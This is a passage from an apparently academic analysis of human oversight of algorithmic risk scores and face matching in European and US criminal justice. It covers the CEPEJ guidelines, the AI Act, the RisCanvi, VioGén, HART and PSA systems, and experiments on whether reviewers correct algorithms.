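A study attached to the charter describes a judge who releases a woman despite a risk of reoffending, because the judge gives more weight to her role in protecting her children. The software might predict the risk more accurately than the judge, but it can't rank these values. This makes it harder to measure whether judges improve on an algorithm. If the woman reoffends, a simple count would record the judge's decision as an error, even if the judge knowingly accepted the risk.

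The same study is more specific about reasons than the fifth principle. It says that whenever a judge suggests using an algorithm, the party should be able to see and challenge its scientific validity, the weight of each factor and any wrong conclusions. The defendant could then contest the score before the judge relied on it, which is much more useful than an explanation after the decision. But outside experts prepared the study, and this right appears only there, not in the five principles.

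The experts also worried that judges would feel pressure to follow predictions. A judge who goes against one takes on more responsibility, and may be reluctant to do so if voters can remove them or if they risk disciplinary action. If a released defendant with a high score commits a crime, anyone can see that the judge ignored a warning, whereas nobody finds out if a detained defendant would not have reoffended.

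### From certification to a questionnaire

CEPEJ called it "desirable" for organisations to regularly review how they apply the charter and, where appropriate, explain why they have not applied parts of it. It also suggested that independent authorities could check their use of the charter. None of this is compulsory, so CEPEJ looked for a way to give the principles more practical effect.

Quiniou (2020), in *Possible introduction of a mechanism for certifying artificial intelligence tools and services*, examined how AI tools for courts might be certified. A certifier could check how a model learns, what data it uses and whether its results harm fundamental rights. Certification is normally voluntary, but the law can make it mandatory. A mandatory scheme could keep uninterpretable systems out of the courts, though it might also exclude smaller companies that could not afford to comply. Systems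 that keep learning are harder to certify, because the model a judge uses may differ from the one the certifier approved. Quiniou therefore thought they needed continuous monitoring.

In 2023 CEPEJ adopted a less demanding instrument, the *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter*, which Quiniou helped to develop. The tool, revised in June 2025, is a questionnaire with 29 main questions. The officials who buy or develop a system for the courts fill it in, or ask the supplier to do so. CEPEJ recommends that they discuss the answers with a supervisory group, but no outside body has to approve them. At worst, a bad answer leads to the advice "you should reconsider deploying this AI system".

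That advice appears, for example, if a system is meant to make decisions but can't systematically give legal grounds for them. On human intervention, the questionnaire is surprisingly lenient:

- It asks whether a human alternative to the system is available. Answering "no" produces no warning.
- It asks whether the system plays a part in decisions to deprive someone of liberty and, if so, whether it encourages release and alternatives to prison. Here too, "no" produces no warning.
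- The five questions on user control cover whether users know that they are dealing with AI, whether it is likely to make mistakes, and what documentation and training they receive. None asks whether a judge can depart from the output or a party can object to it.

A court could therefore answer everything under "user control" satisfactorily without giving judges or parties the main protections in the fifth principle.

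The question about liberty also implies that a good system leans towards release. This leaning is defensible, since wrongful detention is a serious harm, but the judge has to know about it. A judge who believes the software is neutral may take "release" as a sign of low risk, when it partly reflects a preference the designers built in.

### Generative AI in the courtroom

Many courts have since begun to use generative AI, which produces text and other content. In an October 2025 survey, 46% of the 33 member states that responded reported using it in their courts, mostly for summarising documents and other editorial work. None mentioned using it to estimate case outcomes numerically. CEPEJ's *Guidelines on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence for Courts* (2025), adopted that December, cover judges' freedom in much more detail than the charter.

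Outputs are never binding on judges, and using them is never mandatory. Judges still have to give reasons for the judgment itself, but they don't have to give specific reasons for departing from a recommendation. This addresses some of the pressure that the 2018 study described.

Judges should also be able to opt out of receiving suggestions. This may protect their independence better than a right to disagree, because a suggestion can't influence a judge who has never seen it. Developers should not design systems to be as persuasive as possible.

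The guidelines include a right for parties to know which elements of a judgment AI helped to produce. CEPEJ also wants human review of AI-assisted decisions, specific procedures for challenging them, and state liability for harm that generative AI causes.

Some parts of the guidelines are hard to reconcile:

- **Liberty.** Cases that may lead to detention require "full human judicial intervention", with generative AI limited to technical support. Yet CEPEJ also calls for readable explanations of AI recommendations affecting liberty, which a purely technical tool would not make. The stricter passage is the safer one to follow. Even then, a summary of the file could influence the judge by leaving out the defendant's new job.
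- **Opting out.** CEPEJ writes that judges should not have to activate a system themselves, and that procedural law should determine when it is used. This is compatible with a right to opt out only if the judge can switch the system off. Since people tend to leave default settings alone, many judges would probably see the suggestions anyway.
- **Explanations.** Courts should use only interpretable models that reveal their internal decision-making. The Dutch data protection authority has said that nobody can currently explain large neural networks adequately. On a literal reading, then, this rule would exclude the language models that CEPEJ proposes to introduce in three phases, starting with administrative work.

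### What CEPEJ knows about current use

By June 2026, CEPEJ had listed 176 digital tools for the justice sector, 51 of which it added in 2025. According to CEPEJ's *2nd Report on the Use of Artificial Intelligence (AI) in the Judiciary* (2026), which its AI advisory board drafted, 33 of the new tools provide decision support. This category includes software that summarises texts or calculates sentencing scales.

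The board had received no reports of fully automated decisions "without any human supervision". This is only mildly reassuring, because even a clerk who confirms every output without reading the file provides some supervision. The board also found that countries do not systematically collect data on what these tools do in practice. AI reportedly speeds up legal work, but the board saw no evidence that it makes justice fairer or decisions more accurate. Without better data, CEPEJ can't tell how often judges depart from an output, or whether they are right to do so.

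The board also warned about "shadow AI", the unauthorised use of public AI tools by people who work in the courts. If a judge privately asks a chatbot to assess a witness statement, the court doesn't know and so can't inform the defendant. The defendant then can't exercise the rights to know and to object that CEPEJ sets out.

### Prison and probation staff

The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)5 of the Committee of Ministers to member States* (2024) gives governments separate guidance for what happens after sentencing, with 30 principles and rules on AI in prisons and probation. EuroPris' *The Implementation of the Council of Europe Recommendations* (2025), a summary from a European organisation of prison services, groups them into six categories. The principles and rules came fairly early, as a draft of the Council of Europe's *Explanatory Report to Recommendation CM/Rec(2024)XX*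 (2024) cites a review which found that most European jurisdictions did not yet use such tools.

Rule 20 contains the clearest requirement for human involvement. Decisions that follow from a risk assessment "should not be automated", and appropriately designated professionals should take them. This is stricter than Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which allows exceptions by law. But the rule does not describe what the professional has to do, so a prison could designate an officer who approves every recommended security level after a few seconds.

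Under rule 18, software may generate an alert when an offender breaks a condition, but professionals keep the final responsibility. If the alert concerns a missed curfew, a probation officer might phone and learn that the person was in hospital. The recommendation also protects this contact because good relations between staff and offenders help people change their behaviour, so a system that replaced those conversations would conflict with it even if its decisions were accurate.

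Rule 26 of the recommendation gives people a right to know the reasons for AI-based decisions about their recruitment and professional development, and to request human review. This covers a prison officer who is refused a promotion because of such a decision. The recommendation doesn't expressly give the same right to reasons to a prisoner who is refused a move to an open prison because of a risk score, although the prisoner has more at stake. It does call for human review and a complaint procedure when such a decision affects human rights, and for the system's logic to be explainable "at a reasonable level".

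### The European Parliament's resolution

The EU has also adopted non-binding principles for criminal justice. On 6 October 2021, the European Parliament passed a resolution by 377 votes to 248, with 62 abstentions. In *Artificial intelligence in criminal law and its use by the police* (2021), the Parliament recognised the potential benefits of AI but highlighted significant risks to fundamental rights. *EP Resolution on AI in Criminal Law and Policing* (Pingen, 2021) reports that the majority saw uses for AI against money laundering, terrorist financing and online sexual abuse, and was also aware of the potential for bias and discrimination.

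The Parliament acted on its own initiative, and the resolution created no duties for police or courts. But unlike CEPEJ, the Parliament is a legislator, and it later helped adopt the AI Act.

### Principles and binding duties side by side

The table compares four principles with the binding rules that specifically address automated decisions or AI in criminal justice in the EU. It leaves out general rights, such as the right to appeal.

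| | A human decides | The human can depart from the output | The person gets reasons | The person can contest an AI-assisted decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ethics text | 2025 guidelines for courts; rule 20 of the 2024 recommendation | Principle 5 of the 2018 charter; 2025 guidelines | Study attached to the charter; 2025 guidelines, in part | Principle 5 of the charter; principle 6 of the 2024 recommendation |
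| Binding rule | Article 11, Law Enforcement Directive | Articles 14 and 26, AI Act | Article 86, AI Act | Empty |
| Whom it binds | Member states, and through national law their criminal justice authorities | Providers and deployers of high-risk systems | Deployers of high-risk systems | Empty |
| Who enforces it | Data protection authorities and courts | National AI authorities | National AI authorities | Empty |
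| From when | 2018 | December 2027; August 2030 for older systems meant for public authorities | Formally August 2026, in practice probably December 2027 | Empty |
| Remedy | Human intervention, if a law authorises the automated decision | Empty | An explanation | Empty |

Six cells are empty. The one in the second column is there because the AI authorities can't reopen a defendant's case.

Article 11 gives a right to human intervention only if the decision was solely automated. A defendant whose judge relied on a score can appeal, and can argue under Article 6 of the European Convention on Human Rights that the trial was unfair, but has no specific EU right to object to the score itself. Prisoners depend largely on national complaint procedures. The Council of Europe's Framework Convention on AI would support some remedies, but it is not yet in force.

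The filled cells also look better than the current position. In December 2026 only the first column is fully in operation.

### Preparation for law, or a substitute for it

On a favourable reading, ethics principles prepare binding law and help courts interpret it. The order of events fits this reading, since in 2018 CEPEJ wanted judges to be able to depart from an output, and in 2024 the EU legislated for systems that people can override. CEPEJ's 2025 guidelines also connect its work to binding law, referring throughout to the European Convention on Human Rights and drawing on the AI Act. *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Administration of Justice* (2026) likewise examines the charter alongside the AI Act and the Framework Convention to develop rules for judges and prosecutors.

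A criminal court could use the charter to interpret the right to a fair trial. The best precedent comes from data protection, where the Amsterdam courts applied a test from non-binding guidelines.

The charter came before the AI Act, but that doesn't show that it influenced the Act. Human oversight was a common idea by 2018, and legislators could have taken it from many places, including Article 22 of the GDPR. A drafting record that cites the charter, or a judgment that relies on it to exclude a score, would be stronger evidence.

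On the less favourable reading, the principles take the place of law, and the charter itself offers some support for this. Its attached study argues that merely adopting a legal framework for AI "seems vain" because digital technology crosses borders, and recommends "cyberethics" rules, independent monitoring and quality labels. CEPEJ has since produced a certification study, a questionnaire and further guidelines, none of which a defendant can enforce. Meanwhile, courts have introduced the tools without systematically measuring their effects.

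CEPEJ has no power to legislate, so it was not choosing guidelines over a statute when it published them. The 2018 study also predates the AI Act, and CEPEJ's advisory board now tells courts to prepare for the Act's binding duties. The criticism that guidelines are used as a substitute for law is more convincing against governments, which can point to principles they have endorsed while leaving their codes of criminal procedure unchanged.

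Each reading fits a different part of the table. For the power to depart from an output, the favourable reading is plausible, because the principles came before a binding rule with a start date and an authority to enforce it. For the right to contest an AI-assisted decision, the EU has adopted no equivalent rule in the eight years since the charter, and the principle has so far served mainly as a substitute for one. National parliaments could act without waiting for the EU, by requiring prosecutors to disclose any risk score before a hearing and letting the defendant ask a judge who has not seen the score to exclude it.

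## Risk scores and face matches in police and prison practice

Judges and police officers who receive a risk score are nearly always free to disagree with it. Four European systems, used in Durham, Catalonia, most of Spain and London, give some idea of how often people do so. In each, software gave police or prison staff a score or a match, and the staff formally made the decision. The evidence ranges from one official's spoken estimate to a count by researchers who watched the officers at work.

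### Durham's custody officers

Durham Constabulary's Harm Assessment Risk Tool (HART) rated arrested people as being at low, moderate or high risk of reoffending. *Algorithmic risk assessment policing models* (Oswald, Grace and colleagues, 2018) reports that "high" meant a forecast of a serious offence within two years, "moderate" a less serious offence and "low" no offence. A moderate rating made someone a candidate for Checkpoint, a rehabilitation programme offered as an alternative to prosecution.

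Officers still made the final decision, but the EDPS reports that they frequently followed the tool's recommendation, which it calls a classic case of automation bias. It also borrows the term "quasi-automation" for human decisions shaped by a system's recommendations.

That diagnosis goes further than the evidence, which is that officers "frequently" followed the tool, with no figure given. They would also have done so if they had often reached the same view on their own, so showing deference would require knowing what they would have decided without the rating. No court appears to have ruled on HART, and Durham had stopped using it by 2021.

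### RisCanvi in Catalan prisons

Prisons in Catalonia have used RisCanvi ("risk change" in Catalan) to score prisoners since 2009. It now estimates five risks: self-harm, violence inside the prison, breaking the terms of a sentence (for example by not returning from leave), reoffending in general, and violent reoffending. Staff interview each prisoner about every six months and enter their findings. A short version with 10 factors gives a low or high result, and a full version with 43 factors gives low, medium or high.

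The calculation can be very simple. Dribia Data Research's *Informe Tiresias* (2024), an audit commissioned by the Catalan authorities, gives a worked example for violence inside the prison. The short version adds 3 points each for a history of violence, behaviour problems in prison, and a drug or alcohol problem. It adds 2 for a lack of money and subtracts 3 if the prisoner is convicted rather than awaiting trial. The cut-off for high risk is 5 points. A convicted prisoner with a violent history and no money scores −3 + 3 + 2 = 2, which is low.

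Anyone could check that sum on paper, but Dribia Data Research found that the software does not clearly show staff why it assigned a level. Euronews (2024) reported that interviews for another audit revealed confusion among frontline staff about how the final level is reached. The unclear screen and secret formulas hinder understanding more than the model's complexity does.

About 750 people work with RisCanvi every day, according to AlgorithmWatch's *In Catalonia, the RisCanvi algorithm helps decide whether inmates are paroled*. About 100 of them are "validators", who decide whether the information their colleagues entered fits the level the algorithm produced, and who can disagree with that level. The result informs decisions about leave, transfers and parole. When a prisoner applies for parole, the prison's team sends the judge a report, and in Catalonia the algorithm supplies part of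 it (Pascual, 2021, in El País).

Formally, this meets the Council of Europe's 2024 recommendation that professionals make the decisions that follow a risk assessment. But Alemán Aróstegui (2023), in *El uso del RisCanvi en la toma de decisiones penitenciarias*, found no legal provision specifying which decisions RisCanvi results may inform or whether the results may be decisive. Any duty to justify departing from the results would therefore have to come from the prison administration's instructions.

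Dribia tested the forecasts of violent reoffending by applying the current algorithm retrospectively to a small dataset of people who left prison in 2015, with records up to 2020. The full version rated as high risk about 28% of those who committed another violent offence and 10% of those who did not. Roughly 7% reoffended violently. At these rates, about 70 out of 1,000 people would reoffend violently. The algorithm would rate 19 of them as high risk, along with 92 others, so about 83% of the high ratings would go to people who do not commit another violent offence.

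A validator could not have caught all 92 of those ratings as mistakes. About 17% of people with a high rating reoffend violently, compared with 7% overall, so the rating has some predictive value. A validator can spot a conviction that a colleague entered wrongly, but can't tell which one of six similar prisoners will reoffend violently.

The procedure is also much more likely to reveal a wrong "high" than a wrong "low". A high result on the short version leads to the full version, and people convicted of violent offences go straight to the full version. Most other prisoners with low results get no second assessment until the next round. The short version flagged none of the prisoners who went on to break the terms of their sentence. It also missed self-harm more often among women than among men, and a missed case may mean that nobody tries to prevent the self-harm.

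Dribia wrote that Article 22 of the GDPR does not apply to RisCanvi because a human will always validate the result manually. This assumes without proof that the validation is meaningful, much as the first Amsterdam court did when it accepted Uber's description of its fraud team. Article 11 of the Law Enforcement Directive, which covers the execution of sentences, is probably more relevant, but its application also depends on whether the validators meaningfully intervene.

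AlgorithmWatch reports that prisoners find it very difficult to appeal against their risk scores because judges treat the prison administration, not the algorithm, as the decision-maker. Martínez Garay (2025), in *Tres sistemas de policía predictiva en España*, adds that prosecutors tend to give medium and high ratings great weight without considering how often those ratings are wrong. The study recommends using low ratings to give prisoners more freedom, but advises against automatically making conditions stricter for prisoners with high ratings.

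RisCanvi was still in use in February 2025, when the Catalan government planned to update the algorithm that year, and there is no sign that the government has since withdrawn it. According to the Catalan newspaper Ara (2025), 7,302 prisoners were involved in violent incidents between 2017 and 2022. At the time, 5,785 of them had no valid assessment, and so no current score to review, because staff had not assessed them or the assessment was more than six months old.

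### VioGén, where police may only raise the score

VioGén estimates the risk that a woman who has reported violence by a partner or former partner will suffer more of it. Police use it throughout Spain except in Catalonia and the Basque Country, which have their own tools. In the version that ran until 2024, an officer answered 35 questions about the case and the software assigned one of five risk levels, from "not appreciable" to "extreme".

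The level automatically determines what police protection the woman receives. The lowest level provides mostly information and advice, while the highest includes permanent protection for her and surveillance of her children's school. The level also determines how soon the police must reassess the case. Martínez Garay, García Ortiz and colleagues give the limits as 90 days for the lowest level and 72 hours for the highest.

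An officer may never lower the level, but may raise it if circumstances that the form does not cover make this necessary to protect the woman. The officer also writes a personal safety plan, which can't cancel any of the automatic measures. In 2019, the ministry added a separate scale for the risk of homicide, which raises a low level to medium or high if it detects a high risk.

The rule is one-way because the police would rather protect a woman who turns out to be safe than miss one in danger. In an early study of 407 cases, which Martínez Garay reanalyses, VioGén rated 196 women as being at some risk, and 17 of them reported new violence within three months. Of the 211 women rated as being at no appreciable risk, 3 did. The police therefore protected 179 women who reported nothing further, although the protection may have kept some of them safe.

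The rule is defensible as long as judges don't treat the police risk level as binding. It seems to conflict with the 2018 EU guidelines, which require a reviewer to have the authority to change a decision, because the officer can't lower a score. But the officer can raise it, which is the change that matters to the woman. Police protection hardly restricts the man's rights, and only a judge can order serious restrictions, such as detention before trial.

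Martínez Garay and colleagues calculate what could happen if every man with a homicide alert were detained. In the first nine months of 2024, VioGén had on average about 11,000 cases a month with such an alert. Each year, about 16 women are killed by a partner or former partner they had already reported, and the homicide scale would identify about 13 of them at best. Detaining the men in all 11,000 cases would therefore mean about 846 detentions for each killing prevented. The ratio is rough because it compares a monthly caseload with a yearly number of deaths, but a more exact one would hardly make mass detention acceptable.

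Judges do not seem to treat the VioGén level as decisive. Martínez Garay's team interviewed nine of the 16 specialised judges in the Valencia region and searched a national database of appeal decisions. They found only 104 decisions that discussed the level in connection with protective measures, whereas women requested such measures 37,270 times in 2021 alone.

The power to raise a level has not prevented serious underestimates either. Between 2007 and 2016, partners or former partners killed 94 women who had reported them, and VioGén had placed 64 of these women in its two lowest levels. The number is high partly because most cases are in those levels. Relative to population, foreign-born women were about five times as likely as Spanish-born women to be killed this way after a complaint, but less than twice as likely to have a rating of medium or above. Martínez Garay cautions that the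 data are incomplete. Still, officers could raise the level in such cases if they knew to look for them.

Forensic doctors can arrive at a lower risk level than the police. In 117 assessments between March 2021 and March 2022, they reached the same level as the police in 53 cases, a higher one in 40 and a lower one in 24. The doctors used the same formula as the police and got different results mainly because they gave it different answers, so the 55% of cases in which the levels differed overstates how often they departed from the formula. They can interview the accused man and assess mental disorders, and by then the woman may be calmer and remember more. The sample is also unusual, since judges mostly request these assessments in doubtful or serious cases.

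According to the official guide, forensic assessments should filter out some of the police's false alarms. There were 117 assessments in a year, too few to do this on any useful scale.

Martínez Cristóbal argues that automation bias and institutional caution lead VioGén and RisCanvi staff to set aside their own judgment, and that the AI Act's oversight requirement fails in practice. The point about caution fits VioGén's rules well, but the claim about the AI Act is premature because its oversight duties do not apply yet.

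The Act's rules may never apply to parts of these systems. Martínez Garay's team thinks that neither tool meets the Act's definition of AI because neither keeps learning after deployment. That seems too strict, since the definition says only that an AI system "may" adapt. But experts chose the weights for three of RisCanvi's five scores, while software derived the weights for the other two from past cases. The Act might therefore cover only those two of the five scores that a validator sees.

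A new version, VioGén 2, replaced the old one in January 2025 and remains in use. The figures above all concern earlier versions.

### Where the 3% and 95% figures come from

The evidence behind two figures often cited as proof that staff merely approve what these systems produce is weaker than their frequent repetition suggests. The first is that RisCanvi staff disagree in about 3% of cases, and the second is that VioGén officers accept about 95% of scores.

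The clearest source on RisCanvi is Jordi Camps, who headed the Catalan rehabilitation service. In an interview with AlgorithmWatch, he estimated that the algorithm's result matches the validators' "in 95% of cases, if not more". This figure is not a published count, and it covers agreement on the risk level, not how often judges or prison boards follow the algorithm in parole decisions.

The 3% figure seems to come from the newspaper La Vanguardia, whose reporting the Spanish magazine Telos cites on whether the algorithm or the professional prevails. The figure is consistent with Camps's "if not more". The Eticas Foundation, which audits algorithms, likewise writes that staff seem to accept RisCanvi's result by default in most cases.

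The rate at which validators depart from the algorithm also depends on whether each assessment or each level counts as a case. Each full assessment now produces five levels, so if validators change one level in 15% of assessments, they change only 3% of all levels. Someone arguing that the validators are independent could cite the 15%, and a critic could cite the 3%.

Dribia's audit also lists "discrepancies" of 0.32% to 7.99% between the live system's output and the auditors' own reconstruction of the algorithm. These percentages do not measure how often validators overrode the system.

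The 95% figure for VioGén seems to have spread through an outside audit that the Eticas Foundation published in 2022. It is easy to confuse with Camps's estimate, which concerns a different tool. If the figure is right, officers raised the risk level in about 5% of cases. The rules don't let them lower it, so the figure doesn't measure how often they thought the level was too high. If officers considered 5% of levels too low and 20% too high, they would disagree with a quarter of the scores, but the recorded acceptance rate would still be 95%.

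### Face matches on London's streets

Between 2016 and 2019, London's Metropolitan Police tested live facial recognition. Cameras scanned passers-by, and software compared their faces with a watchlist. When the software found a likely match, officers in a control room compared the two images, and officers on the street could stop the person. The officers could dismiss any match.

Fussey and Murray (2019) observed six of these trials for their *Independent Report on the London Metropolitan Police Service's Trial of Live Facial Recognition Technology*. They could analyse 42 matches. Officers rejected 16 as not credible and accepted 26. Four of those 26 people disappeared into the crowd before officers could reach them. Officers stopped the other 22, and identity checks showed that eight of the matches were correct and 14 were wrong.

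The officers therefore departed from the software 38% of the time, far more often than the figures for Spain suggest. Yet almost two thirds of the people they stopped had been wrongly matched. Even if all 16 rejections were correct, the officers caught only 16 of at least 30 wrong matches. They may have caught fewer, because nobody checked the people they let go.

Fussey and Murray also saw officers on the street sometimes act before colleagues in the control room had finished comparing the images, and described a presumption in favour of intervening. They thought it highly possible that a court would find the trials unlawful, partly because no law explicitly authorised them.

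The force has since made live facial recognition routine and was still using it in 2026. Its own *Live Facial Recognition Annual Report* (2025) records about 2,000 alerts in the year to September 2025, of which ten were false. At that level of accuracy, an officer who accepted every match would be right more than 99% of the time. A very low rejection rate would therefore be unsurprising, but it would not show whether officers could still recognise a false match.

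Human review is easier to test on London's face matches, because an identity check usually shows within minutes whether a match was right. A Catalan validator may wait years to learn whether a released prisoner reoffends, and will never learn what a prisoner who stayed inside would have done if released.

### What a low departure rate can mean

An override rate alone can't show whether reviewers changed the right outputs, as the earlier example of two reviewers with the same 5% rate showed. It also can't show why reviewers changed so few. At least five explanations fit the Spanish figures, and each would produce a different pattern in the data.

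| Why reviewers rarely depart from the score | What would help to show it |
|---|---|
| They defer to it | They choose different levels when they judge a case before seeing the score |
| The score is accurate | They choose the same levels without seeing it, and later events support them |
| Departing takes more effort or courage than agreeing | They depart more often once they also have to give reasons for agreeing |
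| They have already used their judgment in answering the questions | Two officers answer the same questions differently, or one changes an answer after seeing the score |
| The rules allow changes in one direction only | They report disagreements that they were not allowed to act on |

The fourth explanation is that officers may have no reason to change a score that their own judgment has already influenced. The two police officers whom Martínez Garay's team interviewed said that nearly every question in VioGén requires some judgment, such as whether a man's jealousy is exaggerated. An officer who thinks the risk level is too high could also get around the ban on lowering it by going back and changing an answer. Such a change would appear in a log of edited answers but not in a count of overrides.

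Justifying an override takes paperwork, and the EDPS notes that reviewers may also fear the consequences if the recommendation they rejected later proves correct. As with judges who go against a prediction, a mistake is likely to come to light only if it favoured the prisoner.

Caution can also be counterproductive. Alemán Aróstegui describes how some high-risk prisoners in Catalonia reached the end of their sentences without gradual release, although studies link it to less reoffending. In 2019 the administration introduced a special procedure to reduce the harm.

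Later events are an imperfect check on a risk score's accuracy, because the score can change what happens. If staff watch a prisoner closely after a high rating for self-harm and he comes to no harm, the rating looks wrong even though the supervision may have saved him. Dribia found that RisCanvi has no access to records of such interventions. Without them, nobody can properly distinguish false alarms from successful prevention.

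An average can also hide differences between validators. If 97 validators never changed a risk level and three changed every one, the overall rate would be 3%, assuming equal caseloads. Comparing validators who handle similar prisoners would reveal the difference, which the algorithm's accuracy could not explain.

Controlled trials can test some of these explanations more cleanly, but a prison service could also learn much from its ordinary work. Catalonia could try the Dutch authority's check on a random one in twenty assessments, with reviewers deciding before they see the algorithm's output. If validators still agreed with the algorithm about as often as they do now, deference would be unlikely to explain why they so rarely depart from it. If agreement fell from 97% to 70%, the score would clearly be influencing them, and the service could start to examine whether the score was improving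 their judgment or replacing it.

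## Experiments on whether reviewers correct algorithms

Validators in Catalonia may agree with RisCanvi because they defer to it or because they would have chosen the same risk level anyway. Experimenters can tell these explanations apart by showing an algorithm's output to some reviewers, withholding it from others, and comparing the two groups' decisions.

Their results bear on three questions that people often confuse: whether reviewers notice when the software is wrong, whether they change the wrong outputs and leave the right ones alone, and whether the human and the software together decide better than either would alone. The bank's clerk could notice a wrong score and still follow it. A clerk who corrects ten wrong scores might also wrongly change twenty right ones. Even a clerk who improves the software's decisions might have decided better still without seeing its scores.

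### Professionals who knew the advice was biased

The European experiment closest to the bank example comes from the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. For *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues recruited 1,411 human resources and banking professionals in Italy and Germany in summer 2023.

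The researchers first needed applicants whose real performance they knew. They had 528 members of the public add up numbers for five minutes, to test how well they would work, and play a game in which they received money and chose how much to pay back. They then trained software to predict these results. A "generic" version used gender and nationality and strongly favoured men and, to a lesser extent, Germans, while a "fair" version used neither characteristic.

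Each professional chose between two applicants 12 times, and their pay depended on how one of the chosen applicants had performed. About a third had no software, a third had the fair version and a third had the generic one. The researchers told the group with the generic version that relying on the software might lead them to discriminate, and showed them how each characteristic affected an applicant's grade. These professionals therefore didn't have to discover the bias themselves.

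Professionals who used the generic version were as likely to follow it as others were to follow the fair version. Without software, the professionals favoured women. The fair version removed this preference, while the generic version led them to discriminate against women. The fair version did not reduce bias based on nationality.

The professionals also distrusted good advice. Even when the software graded one applicant two steps above the other, they chose that applicant only about 55% of the time, little better than chance. Most would have earned significantly more by always following the software, whichever version they had. Instead, the professionals earned no more than the people without it.

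Gaudeul and colleagues call this algorithm aversion rather than automation bias. The label could mislead, because the generic version still changed which group the professionals favoured. A recommendation that always pushes in the same direction can have a clear overall effect even if it only weakly influences each choice. So even if a bank's clerks often ignore the software, that doesn't show that they prevent discrimination.

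What counts as an error in this experiment is also debatable. The generic version predicted performance better, with about 92% accuracy against 85%, although the researchers did not test this on a separate group of people. A professional paid by results therefore had a reason to follow it. But as *Automation Bias in the AI Act* (2025) points out, human oversight under Article 14 also has to protect fundamental rights, so an overseer has to apply discrimination law as well as check accuracy. This makes it harder to establish what an unbiased overseer would have decided.

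The stakes were only a few euros, but follow-up interviews with 13 of the professionals suggest that the problem might be worse in real jobs. The interviewees tended to put their employer's interests before their own view of fairness. They also wanted guidance on when to override the software. EU Policy Lab's *Understanding the impact of Human-AI interaction on discrimination* (2025) therefore recommends clear rules on overriding and continuous monitoring of the decisions people make with AI.

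### How a score changes what people weigh

A reviewer can disagree with a score and still be influenced by it. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2020) tested this in an online experiment with 2,140 lay participants, who made simulated government decisions with or without a risk score. The score led participants to give risk more weight relative to other considerations.

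Even an accurate risk score may lead to a worse decision. A judge deciding on release before trial has to weigh the risk of a new crime against the defendant's liberty, job and children. An accurate score improves the judge's estimate of that risk, but it may also make the judge give less weight to everything else.

Green and Chen warned that the shift could increase racial disparities. Suppose 10 out of 100 defendants in one group and 8 out of 100 in another have a risk above 60%, while 30 and 20 have a risk above 40%. A judge who detains people above 60% detains two more from the first group than from the second. If seeing scores makes the judge more cautious, and the judge starts detaining people above 40%, the difference grows to ten, although no score has changed.

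Experiments in which lay participants make imaginary decisions are weak evidence about judges. However, *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms* (Green, 2022) cites simulations in which judges and law students also gave risk more weight after seeing a score. People seem not to notice this effect, so asking reviewers whether the score influenced them won't reveal much.

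Green and Chen's *Disparate Interactions* reports an earlier experiment on how accurately people predict reoffending. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi's review, *Man and Machine* (2026), participants who saw an algorithm's score predicted more accurately than those who didn't, but less accurately than the algorithm alone.

### Judges who did or did not see the score

The first randomised trial with real judges, in Dane County, Wisconsin, tested the Public Safety Assessment (PSA), a points score based on a defendant's age and eight facts about their criminal history. The PSA rates the risk that the person will miss a court date, commit a new crime or commit a violent one, and a formula turns the ratings into a recommendation. The judge can require cash bail or release the person on a signed promise to return to court.

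The judge saw the PSA only in randomly selected cases. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (Imai, Jiang and colleagues, 2020) gives a first analysis of the trial. *Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2024) later used 1,891 of its cases to examine whether the score made the judge's decisions more accurate.

Nobody can observe what a defendant who had to post bail would have done without that condition. Random assignment avoids part of this problem. Suppose each group has 1,000 defendants, and the judge releases 750 of them without bail. Without the score, 150 of those released commit a new crime and 600 don't. With the score, 140 do and 610 don't.

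- **Mistaken releases** fall from 150 to 140, which the researchers can count.
- **Unnecessary bail** is harder to measure. Let *H* be the number of defendants in a group who would commit no crime if released without bail. Nobody knows *H*, but it should be about the same in both groups because chance decided who went where. The judge required unnecessary bail from *H* − 600 people without the score and *H* − 610 with it. The difference is 10, whatever *H* is.

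The score would therefore have prevented about 20 errors per 1,000 cases, even though the total number of errors remains unknown. (This works only if seeing the score affects defendants' behaviour through the judge's decision alone. The researchers therefore did not tell defendants whether the judge had seen it.)

In the actual trial, Ben-Michael and colleagues found no significant change in the judge's error rate. The data were interim and covered about 40% of the enrolled cases, so a small benefit remains possible.

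The PSA never made the decision itself, so the researchers could only estimate a range for how it would have performed alone. But they found that it would have required unnecessary bail more often than the judge did. How much this matters depends on how bad each kind of error is. If the aim is to prevent violent crime, the judge was preferable even if an unnecessary bail decision counts only 0.35 times as much as a mistaken release. If the aim is to prevent missed court dates, the judge was preferable only if it counts at least 1.63 times as much. The researchers found Llama 3, a language model from 2024, similarly harsh, but this is weak evidence about today's far stronger models.

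A second trial, in four Utah counties, was much larger. Imai, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *Triage Score*, describe 9,855 cases in which judges decided from paper files, without a hearing. These judges worked more like the bank's clerk than the Wisconsin judge did. The published counts show how far decisions matched the PSA's recommendation:

| | Wisconsin | Utah |
|---|---|---|
| Decisions that matched the recommendation when the judge had not seen it | 70% | 42% |
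| Decisions that matched when the judge had seen it | 76% | 48% |
| Releases without cash bail, not seen | 75% | 18% |
| Releases without cash bail, seen | 74% | 24% |
| Usual direction of disagreement | The judge was more lenient | The judge was harsher |

The top row shows agreement when the judge does not see the recommendation, a figure missing from the Catalan data. The Wisconsin judge would have matched the recommendation in 70% of cases without seeing it, so most of the 76% agreement when the judge did see it was not deference. In both places, seeing the score raised agreement by only about six percentage points.

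In Utah, judges released more people after seeing the score, but the counts alone don't show whether they released the right people. Imai and colleagues add that a risk score predicts only what will happen if the judge does not intervene. Some defendants would not offend with or without bail, and some would offend in both cases. Bail prevents some of the others from offending and may lead the rest to offend. A judge who ignores a high score may therefore be right even if the person later offends, because bail might not have prevented the offence.

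### When two are worse than one

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude from mostly American research on criminal justice that risk scores have had at most modest effects on judges. They see no sign of over-reliance and cite a study in which the recommendations' influence declined over time. This is good evidence that judges do not simply obey software, but weaker evidence about whether they override it in the right cases.

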